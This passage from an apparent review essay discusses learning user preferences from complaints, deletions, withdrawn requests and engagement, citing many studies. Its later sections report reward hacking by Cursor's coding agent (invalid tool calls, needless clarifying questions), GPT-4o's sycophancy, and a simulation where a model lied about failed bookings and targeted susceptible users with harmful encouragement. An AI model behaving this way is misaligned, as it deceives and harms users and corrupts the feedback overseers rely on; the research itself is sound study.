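| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
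| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training improved results in three of four cases on the short questions but worsened them in all four on the hard ones. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any of this training.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it hides this. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two language models revise each original answer, once with the complaint and once without it. An AI judge that could read the complaint checked whether each revision had dealt with it. Including the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

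Then they had the judge compare the two revisions directly, as earlier researchers had done. This time its instructions included the conversation up to the original question but not the complaint. In cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

So one evaluation measured whether the revision did what the user wanted, and the other measured which revision looked like the better reply to her first message. Liu and colleagues had already found that this difference matters. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it didn't.

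The judge can reasonably disagree with the user. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, a judge that sees only the first request has no reason to prefer the vegan recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such personal requests by keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. But users can also be mistaken. Human annotators who checked whether revisions had dealt with real complaints agreed only weakly with the AI judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the rise from 70% to 89% is less certain than it looks.

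Their stronger evidence comes from errors they planted, such as swapping cause and effect or reversing a condition in a program. For these errors, the annotators largely agreed with the judge about what had been fixed (a kappa of 0.81), and preferring the unrepaired answer is a mistake. In decisive cases, the judge picked the repaired answer only 55% of the time for the larger model, compared with 81% for the smaller one.

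Part of the reason seems to be that, without a complaint to guide them, the models more often polished the tone and formatting, which the judge rewarded. The judge also had trouble with the same errors that the models couldn't find on their own, so an AI judge is least reliable on the errors where user feedback would help most.

This explains the reward model's preferences well, but not all of the training results. The same GPT-4 judge scored both sets of test questions with the same instructions, yet using complaints raised scores on one set and lowered them on the other. WildBench requests are also usually complete, so the judge wasn't missing a later complaint. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o mini copied some faults from the weak old answer, which it was given along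 with the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided that problem but didn't train any models. Complaints are clearly useful for repairing the answer a user complained about, but it is less clear that they improve the next model.

### Learning from dissatisfaction

Users complain much more often than they praise, and their praise can be a poor signal for training. Liu and colleagues found that the messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users thanked the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request, and others used praise to encourage it to break its rules.

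After a brief initial stage, the DRIFT method learns only from dissatisfaction. Its data come from about 89,000 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 labelled 12% as containing a dissatisfied user and 5% a satisfied one. DRIFT first trains on 491 cases in which a revised answer turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. It then treats each answer that a user complained about as the worse one in a pair, and has the model being trained write a new answer as the better one. It applies direct preference optimisation to these pairs and repeats the process with the improved model. Nobody checks that the new answer is better, but an answer written with the complaint in view should usually be better.

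Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In the best runs, the smaller model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and the larger model's from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6% and the larger model's from 36.7% to 48.8%. Much of that improvement seems to reflect longer answers, because after a correction for length, the smaller model gained only about 3 points and the larger about 2 in the same runs. DRIFT did not make the models more toxic or easier to trick into harmful answers.

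DRIFT's gains are real, but they may have little to do with users. The researchers also ran it on a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, had decided which answers were bad. The larger model then scored 59.3 on WildBench, slightly higher than with real complaints, while the smaller model scored 50.9, slightly lower. Most of the gains may come from pairing a poor old answer with a fresh one. Researchers could test this by replacing the answers users complained about with random ones from the same conversations. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own method and found that, on WildBench, training on questions that had led to complaints worked no better than training on random questions.

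### How much a bare reaction can add

A silent reaction usually suggests at most that something is wrong, whereas a person who complains can explain what it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this difference matters by planting errors and giving models different amounts of information about them. The table shows the percentage of errors the models fixed.

| What the model was told | Larger model | Smaller model |
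|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What was wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Feedback that only marked an answer wrong helped the smaller model about a third as much as feedback that explained how to fix the error. A user's pausing or not copying an answer would probably help less, since a developer can't be sure that either means the answer was wrong.

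The evidence so far supports learning from what users say to the chatbot more than from reactions they never express. Thousands of real conversations support using follow-up messages, although researchers disagree about the gains from training on them. The evidence for mouse movements comes from one small study whose participants had to rate everything, and the correction for missing copies has worked only in simulations. None of these experiments compared expressed and silent reactions from the same users.

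Developers also need expressed signals to interpret silent ones. The random forest learned what mouse movements meant from the workers' choices, and a developer would need some ratings to distinguish users who disliked an answer from those who had no reason to copy it. A more modest use of silent signals would be to decide when to ask for feedback. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that asking for ratings too often makes users less satisfied. If users agreed to the recording, a chatbot could ask only those who stopped reading halfway whether the answer had missed the point.

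## What deleted and withdrawn words show

The deleted line shows that the woman considered calling her manager a bully, but not why she removed it. Her request to mention her illness doesn't show why she took it back either.

### How often people hold back

Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, measured how often people write something and then don't post it. They studied 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. A post or comment counted as withheld if the user typed at least five characters and didn't share it within ten minutes. Facebook's servers received only a record that the user had entered text, not the text or the keystrokes.

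In that time, 71% of users withheld at least one post or comment. They withheld 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments. These figures are probably too high, as Das and Kramer acknowledge, because someone who began a birthday greeting, took a phone call and posted it eleven minutes later counted as withholding it. The measure could also miss people who deleted one sentence and posted the rest, which is closer to what the woman did.

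Das and Kramer conclude that people's sense of their audience is central to whether they withhold a post. Users withheld 34% of status updates, which any of their friends might read, but 25% of posts on a particular friend's timeline. Users whose friends fell into more separate circles also withheld more posts, perhaps because it is hard to write something that suits colleagues, relatives and old schoolmates at once.

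Some of the results fit this explanation less well. Users withheld posts to groups most often (38%), although they knew who was in the group. People who made more use of groups and friend lists also withheld more, though the researchers had expected them to withhold less. Das and Kramer suggest that a known audience makes people doubt whether a post is relevant enough. That is plausible, but the findings are correlations, and without the text of the withheld posts nobody could check whether a user had feared her audience or just lost interest. Das and Kramer warn against reducing withholding in general, since some of it does people good.

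### Why people hold back

A smaller study, *The Post that Wasn't* (Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues, 2013), asked 18 Facebook users why they held back posts. For a week, participants sent a text message whenever they thought of posting something and decided not to, and researchers then interviewed them about 122 of these items. The most common reason, which applied to 34% of items, was that the post didn't fit how the person wanted to come across. Participants also held back to avoid arguments, to avoid offending people, to avoid boring them, or because posting was inconvenient, and each of these reasons applied to roughly a fifth of the items.

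Participants then rated how likely they would have been to share each item if they could choose exactly who saw it. Based on these ratings, they might have shared 60 of the 122 items, or 49%. One woman had thought of posting about a fight with her boyfriend, but wanted only a few close friends to read it. Another participant held back a video with drug references because of religious relatives.

These answers were hypothetical, the researchers had recruited people who often held things back, and one participant supplied 24 of the items. Many items were ideas that nobody had typed. Still, the participants often wanted to tell somebody something but had no way to reach only that person, so a system that took their silence as a lack of interest would have been wrong about them.

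A chatbot user's audience also includes the company behind the chatbot. *I, Robot?* (2025) includes the diary of someone whose conversations were logged to personalise a language model for a communication aid. The diarist sometimes held back expressions that felt authentic, just to keep the model from learning and repeating them. This is one person's experience. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a participant described removing personal data from prompts or replacing it with fake data. A system that learned from the fake data would learn false information about the user.

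Other edits have nothing to do with an audience. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed people about using AI in job interviews, and some of them could then edit the transcript. The 62 people who could edit freely made 24 edits. Seven fixed typing or formatting errors, seven added something, three changed an answer, and only seven removed or disguised information. For another 60 people, software highlighted personal details and suggested replacements. In this group, 146 of the 148 edits replaced a detail with a label or something vaguer. What an edit means therefore depends partly on what the software has just drawn attention to.

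More detailed recordings of writing don't necessarily show what the writer was thinking. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023), a study of how people write, cites a warning that keystroke logs are often hard to connect to the thinking behind them.

### What a deletion is worth as evidence

Suppose the chatbot considers it equally likely that the woman wants a mild letter or a blunt one. Users who want a mild letter delete a blunt line with probability 0.6, and users who want a blunt letter delete it with probability 0.1. Since the two starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out of Bayes' rule:

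P(mild, given deletion) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Now suppose that 80% of the users who want a blunt letter are afraid that someone is recording what they type, and so also delete the line with probability 0.6. The other 20% still delete it with probability 0.1. Overall, users who want a blunt letter now delete the line with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the calculation becomes

P(mild, given deletion) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

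The woman pressed the same keys, but her deletion has gone from fairly strong evidence to almost none. Deleting the words could mean "I do not want this" or "I do not want this known". The table shows how the conclusion changes with the share of blunt-letter users who are afraid.

| Share who fear being recorded | Probability that they delete the line | Probability that a user who deletes it wants a mild letter |
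|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Fear might also make people who want a mild letter more likely to delete the line. If 80% of them were afraid and deleted it with probability 0.9, the 0.55 would rise to 0.63.

A developer can't tell which row applies by counting deletions. In the example with 80%, users delete the line 55% of the time, but they would delete it just as often if nobody were afraid and 90% of them wanted mild letters. The developer could ask a sample of users which letter they wanted, but people who are afraid of being recorded may not answer honestly.

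Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, prove a more general result. They imagine Alice, who prefers one political blog but reads another because she knows someone is watching and she doesn't want to reveal her views. They assume she always prefers to reveal less, and that her ranking of the blogs doesn't depend on what the observer learns. Even then, whatever she chooses is compatible with every ranking of the blogs. The observer can't get around this by picking which blogs to offer her.

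Stronger assumptions make some inference possible. In one model that Cummings and colleagues propose, a person gets a value u(x) from choosing x, minus a penalty v(x, y) for each option y that she reveals she likes less. If the woman values a blunt letter 1 point more than a mild one, but the penalty for revealing that she wants it is 2 points larger, she will choose the mild one. Researchers can test the model because it rules out some patterns of choice, but it needs choices from sets of more than two options. When people choose between only two options at a time, each pair has its own penalties, and these can be set to explain any choice. Developers mostly collect comparisons between two answers, so this model wouldn't help them much.

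Deletions can still be useful despite the theorem. Few people worry about being watched when they ask for a pasta recipe, so a developer could reasonably assume that someone who deletes "with anchovies" doesn't want anchovies. The problem is serious for subjects such as health, politics and conflicts at work, where a deleted line would otherwise reveal the most.

Cummings and colleagues also point out that observers have a reason to watch secretly, because choices reveal more when people don't know they're being watched. Deletions also reveal more when users don't know about the recording, but recording them secretly conflicts with users' right to withhold what they chose not to send.

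Experiments with simulated users avoid this difficulty. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4 a set of hidden preferences and had it edit drafts to match them. A real person may edit a draft to hide something, but a system could learn from GPT-4's edits without raising that concern.

### When the later wish conflicts with the earlier one

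The woman told the chatbot to mention her illness, then told it not to. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) lists four reasons why someone might ask a chatbot to forget something. They may regret sharing something sensitive, the information may be out of date, they may not want it to influence future answers, or they may fear that it will leak. Only the second reason suggests that the information is no longer true. The woman may also still want the chatbot to mention her illness, just as Sen's polite dinner guest may still want what they declined.

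There is a good case for following the later request. By the time the woman withdraws her first one, she has usually had longer to think and may have seen how the illness looks in the draft. More importantly, she needs to be able to change her mind without having to argue against her earlier request. If the chatbot weighed the two requests against each other, it might keep the illness in because she had sounded more certain the first time.

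Philosophers disagree about whether desires that someone no longer has should count. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he no longer wants to go when the day comes, it seems absurd to say that the ride would be good for him because he once wanted it. Derek Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Someone who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to go only if she still feels like it by then. But Parfit wrote that he wanted to be a poet when he was young, and that this desire was not conditional in this way.

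The case for the earlier self is stronger in medicine. Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the wishes a person expressed before developing severe dementia, even if she now seems content and wants something else, because her earlier wishes reflect her view of what makes her life good. Rebecca Dresser replied that those wishes may mean nothing to the patient as she is now, and that doctors should look after her present interests.

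Most requests to a chatbot are like the evening swim. The woman presumably wanted the letter to mention her illness only if she still wanted that when she sent it. Dworkin's argument also depends on the later self having lost the capacity to make such judgments, and someone who reconsiders for a minute still has that capacity.

Even so, a person's later words can be a poor guide to what they want. A user who has asked four times for a table and received four bad ones may write "forget the table" because he is tired. He still wants a table but has given up on getting one from this chatbot. Similarly, the woman might delete the mention of her illness out of embarrassment, even though including it would get her sick pay that she is entitled to and needs.

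The most worrying withdrawals are those made under pressure. A woman might ask a chatbot how to leave her violent partner, then write "never mind, everything is fine" because he has walked into the room. The chatbot should drop the subject at once, since mentioning it again could endanger her. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude that she doesn't want to leave. A system can obey a withdrawal without treating it as evidence of what the user wants.

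It also matters whether the person can reverse the later decision. If the woman deletes the mention of her illness at two in the morning, she can put it back at nine, but if she adds it at two and sends the letter, she can't make her manager forget it. So a chatbot has more reason to check a late disclosure than a late withdrawal.

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) presents a chat program in which a user's correction replaces the earlier text. In an ordinary chat, a correction appears at the end, and the outdated text stays and can still influence the answers. In this program, a user can say that she should have asked about GDP in 2022, not 2021, and a language model rewrites the whole conversation to match. Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried it on three tasks. They rated it above ordinary chat on all five measures, including ease of use and confidence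 that the chatbot would follow the updated instructions.

Rewriting a request works well for correcting a wrong year, but the rewritten version is a less suitable record of what somebody wants because it leaves out the evidence that they changed their mind. The tasks involved correcting an error, adding a constraint and removing a digression, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about rewriting a request they had withdrawn under pressure or out of shame.

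### What remains after a withdrawal

Asking an ordinary chatbot to forget something often has little effect. Ohrimenko tested two small OpenAI models on 100 invented people. For each person, she gave the models ten facts, asked them to remove one, and then asked about it. The models had been instructed to comply with such requests, but they still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions correctly. On another set of facts, one model's score rose from 89% to 95% after the requests to forget. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact.

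Deleting a message may not remove all the information it revealed, because later answers may depend on it. If a user says that she lives in Paris, the chatbot may recommend places nearby, and those recommendations can still give away her location after she deletes the message. Ohrimenko's solution records which earlier messages the model had in view when it wrote each answer. When the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every answer that depended on it, directly or through other answers. With this method, the models correctly answered 2.5% of the questions about removed facts, close to the 1% and 1.7% they got right with no memory of the conversation. The method can still miss clues in the user's other messages, such as a remark that she runs beside the Seine.

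A chatbot can also remove something from a document and then reveal it while describing the edit. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such remarks revision traces. They found that 2,363 (8.8%) of 26,753 revised replies in three collections of public conversations mentioned the edit. In one collection, WildChat, the rate was 36.8% when the user had withdrawn something and 5.4% when she had replaced it. Many of these remarks were harmless, such as a note that the chatbot had removed code from a web page's buttons.

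Zhang and colleagues measured how much the remarks reveal by giving six language models 100 tasks that involved writing something for another person. In the main test, the user asked the model to include an item, then said, "Actually, don't mention that one." About half of the replies mentioned the edit. Another language model, which saw only the reply, could identify the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases. Human readers did slightly better than this model on a sample of replies, so 13% is probably not an overestimate.

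In one task, the user wanted to send Sam a Saturday schedule so he could plan a car route. She added a family member's IVF appointment and then withdrew it. One model left the appointment out of the schedule, but opened its message to Sam by saying it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out".

Some of these disclosures occur just because a user names something she wants left out. In a version designed to isolate this effect, the user never asked for the item and only said at the end not to mention it. The reader identified the item in 5.9% of those replies, compared with 14.7% when the user had first asked for it. In a test on 1,239 replies, removing the sentence about the edit reduced the number from which the reader could identify the item from 303 to 24, while removing an unrelated sentence of similar length left it at 293.

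The study measures disclosure, not preference learning, since the researchers didn't train the models on the withdrawn requests or try to infer what users wanted. But it shows that a withdrawn request can still affect what a model writes while the request remains in the conversation. If the chatbot introduced the woman's letter with "Here is a version that doesn't mention your illness", and she pasted the whole reply into an email, her manager would learn that she was ill.

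Most of the remarks came before or after the document, so she could avoid most of the risk by copying only the letter. Telling the model that the recipient would see the entire reply helped less. Across the four models given this instruction, the share of replies that mentioned the edit fell from 60% to 36%.

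## What happens when systems are trained on these signals

Most of the studies described so far tested whether a signal could predict what people want. Even a signal that predicts this well can become misleading when a developer trains a system to get more of it. Suppose users usually spend more time on drafts they like. A chatbot rewarded for that time can raise its score by writing better drafts, but also by writing longer or more confusing ones. The more it pads or confuses its drafts, the less the time users spend on them shows what they like.

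Training can also go wrong when the signal reflects an impulse, or when people change their behaviour once they know what the system responds to.

### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, she might have been glad of a refill.

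Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to social media with a model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user continues to the next one, whether or not she wants to stay. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the user may get stuck there. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

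Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could do with the time. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. The probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self is p, which they call "moreishness". On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) items while she is interested, each worth v − W to her. She then sees another p/(1 − p) items that she would rather have skipped, each of which costs her W. So

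average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She doesn't open the app if the second figure would be negative. The table gives some values for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
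| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the session lengthens from 5 items to 7, so a platform that measured only session length couldn't tell the two changes apart. But one change makes the user better off, and the other takes away most of what she gained from the app. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until she gets nothing out of them, and then she suddenly quits.

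Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Increasing p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and raises her welfare from 2.5 to 3.5. Beyond that point her welfare falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 11 items.

The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, so advertising doesn't cause the problem. A browser plug-in that a user installed to improve her own feed would make the same mistake if it learned only from her engagement.

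The model supports giving priority to what people endorse on reflection, but partly because it assumes that priority from the start. If a user avoids the app but keeps scrolling whenever she opens it, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion may not rank using it above or below staying away, which is the same difficulty it had with the article and the clip. The model is consistent with Russell's view that behaviour is the main source of evidence, because it explains how behaviour relates to what people want. But a system would need more than session lengths to estimate p, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect at least a little additional data.

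### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares the tweets that Twitter (now X) selected using predicted engagement with what users said they wanted. In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. That February, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

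The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, this ranking had made people spend more time on the site. Yet users wanted its tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, and wanted its political tweets less. The study compared finished lists of tweets, so it can't show which of the ten predictions caused these effects.

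As an exploratory step, the researchers re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by how much that person had wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Half of the available tweets came from the engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

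These results count against treating engagement as a direct measure of what people want. They only partly support the endorsement view, because a quick answer about a tweet is more considered than two minutes spent looking at it but still far from the careful, informed thought that Harsanyi required. Giving people what they asked for might also have made their feeds more one-sided.

A later study suggests that what people do openly can mislead an algorithm as much as lingering can. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm favoured tended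 to express values they cared less about (−0.15). In a replication, the mismatch appeared only for Democrats.

Users' likes and reposts correlated with their values in both parties, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. X has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes. If arguing with a post leads X to show users more posts like it, they will see more posts they want to argue with. Epstein and colleagues did not test this directly, and their engagement data came from only 149 people.

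A reply is an expressed signal, but the user addresses it to the person who wrote the post, not to the ranking algorithm, so it is a mistake to treat it as a request for more such posts. Requiring signals to be consistent wouldn't correct this, because someone who always argues with hostile posts is consistent. The accounts people choose to follow seem to be a better guide, which again supports the endorsement view.

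### An agent that learned to avoid bad scores

A system trained on people's reactions can also learn to get good reactions without doing what people want, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described both successes and failures of this kind of training.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of their scheme, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected score for a suggestion is

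0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should make a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions. Programmers would still accept about 30, but they would ignore only about 49 instead of 70.

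Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues; dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The account doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

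During training, the agent found two ways to avoid bad scores. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to issue invalid ones on tasks where it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

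To see how the second problem can arise, suppose the agent gets 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit she removes, and 0 for a question. It will then score higher on average by asking whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep an edit, even if her request was perfectly clear. The suggestion model also got 0 for holding back, which worked well there. The programmer loses very little when the model withholds a suggestion, but a needless question leaves her with work she had asked the agent to do.

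Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done. This is plausible for programming, where people find out fairly quickly if something doesn't work. But the published comparison used the same kinds of reaction as the training, so it can't establish that users ended up with better software.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports similar trouble with another system, trained in 2025 to win positive reactions from live users. That system improved, but there was pressure towards reward hacking. The paper's own method predicts several behaviours separately, at several points in time, so that developers can spot a suspicious pattern and penalise it.

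Cursor's results support the view that all behaviour is evidence, because people's ordinary work improved the models without anyone having to rate them. A kept edit may also count for something with those who trust only consistent choices, since the programmer could have removed it at any time. But she may have kept it only because she never noticed it, much as employees stay in a pension plan by default. The needless questions are a bigger problem for the all-behaviour view. The agent had learned to ask them in place of some edits, so a user may have rejected nothing because there was no edit to reject.

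### When users rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this signal had probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. But the update had also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode is reasonable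 evidence that ratings can encourage flattery, but it was not a controlled test.

Other feedback from users didn't reveal the problem either. The small number of people who trialled the new model before its launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy then and relied on its metrics.

More capable models may make this worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a research survey, notes that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user already believes. Reading people more accurately can therefore also make a system better at flattering them.

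People give a thumbs-up deliberately, so developers can't make training safe just by restricting it to what people chose to express. This limits the benefits they can expect from leaving out what people hold back, but it doesn't refute the view that they should leave it out, because that view is about permission. Requiring signals to be consistent over time wouldn't have helped much either, since someone who enjoys flattery probably enjoys it on most days. The endorsement view does better, because many people who like hearing that they are right would not, on reflection, want a chatbot that says so when they are wrong, and a thumbs-up doesn't record that preference.

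### Finding the users who can be fooled

A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery, at least in simulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it to get better ratings. Other language models played the users and rated its answers.

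In one scenario, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. In another, modelled on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

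Most real users wouldn't reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers ran the therapy scenario again with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the information it had about them. It encouraged them to do harmful things while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training pushes a model in this direction. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and that 20% of them approve of sound advice while 90% approve of harmful encouragement. Among the other users, 80% approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement.

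| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

Targeting gets the highest score, but by so little that a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would hardly notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

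The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to exploit people who reward bad behaviour, even if there are only a few of them, provided the model can recognise them. The researchers found similar behaviour in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would.

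The risk of being targeted gives people a reason to hold things back, apart from any right to privacy. A model can target someone only if it can tell her apart from other users. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who rate them, and so can't exploit an individual annotator's weaknesses. A chatbot with access to pauses, deleted confessions and late-night changes of mind would probably identify susceptible users more easily, although the experiment didn't include such signals.

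Russell could reply that the mistake was to maximise approval instead of treating it as evidence. The traveller wanted a flight, and a system that took this into account would not count her thumbs-up for an imaginary booking as success. Bernheim and Rangel could also exclude that thumbs-up, because she misunderstood what she was rating. These are good answers to the booking case, but the therapy case is harder for a criterion based on choice, because a user who asks for encouragement and gets it may fully understand what she is approving. Only the endorsement view gives a clear reason to discount her rating, and only if she would reject it on reflection.

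### Users who train the algorithm

People also learn what systems respond to and change their behaviour accordingly. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about how they used TikTok. Nearly 60% said they tried to influence what the app showed them. One pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy, whether or not they enjoyed them, to steer their feed away from darker content. Another watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end even if they were uninteresting.

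These were people's descriptions of their own behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) observed behaviour directly, in an experiment with a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did affected what came next. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

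Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons an average of 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for those who had heard about listening time. Some of this difference could be people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But nobody had mentioned the buttons to the listening-time group, and they still used them less than people who had received no information about the algorithm. They seem to have decided that pressing the buttons was no longer worthwhile.

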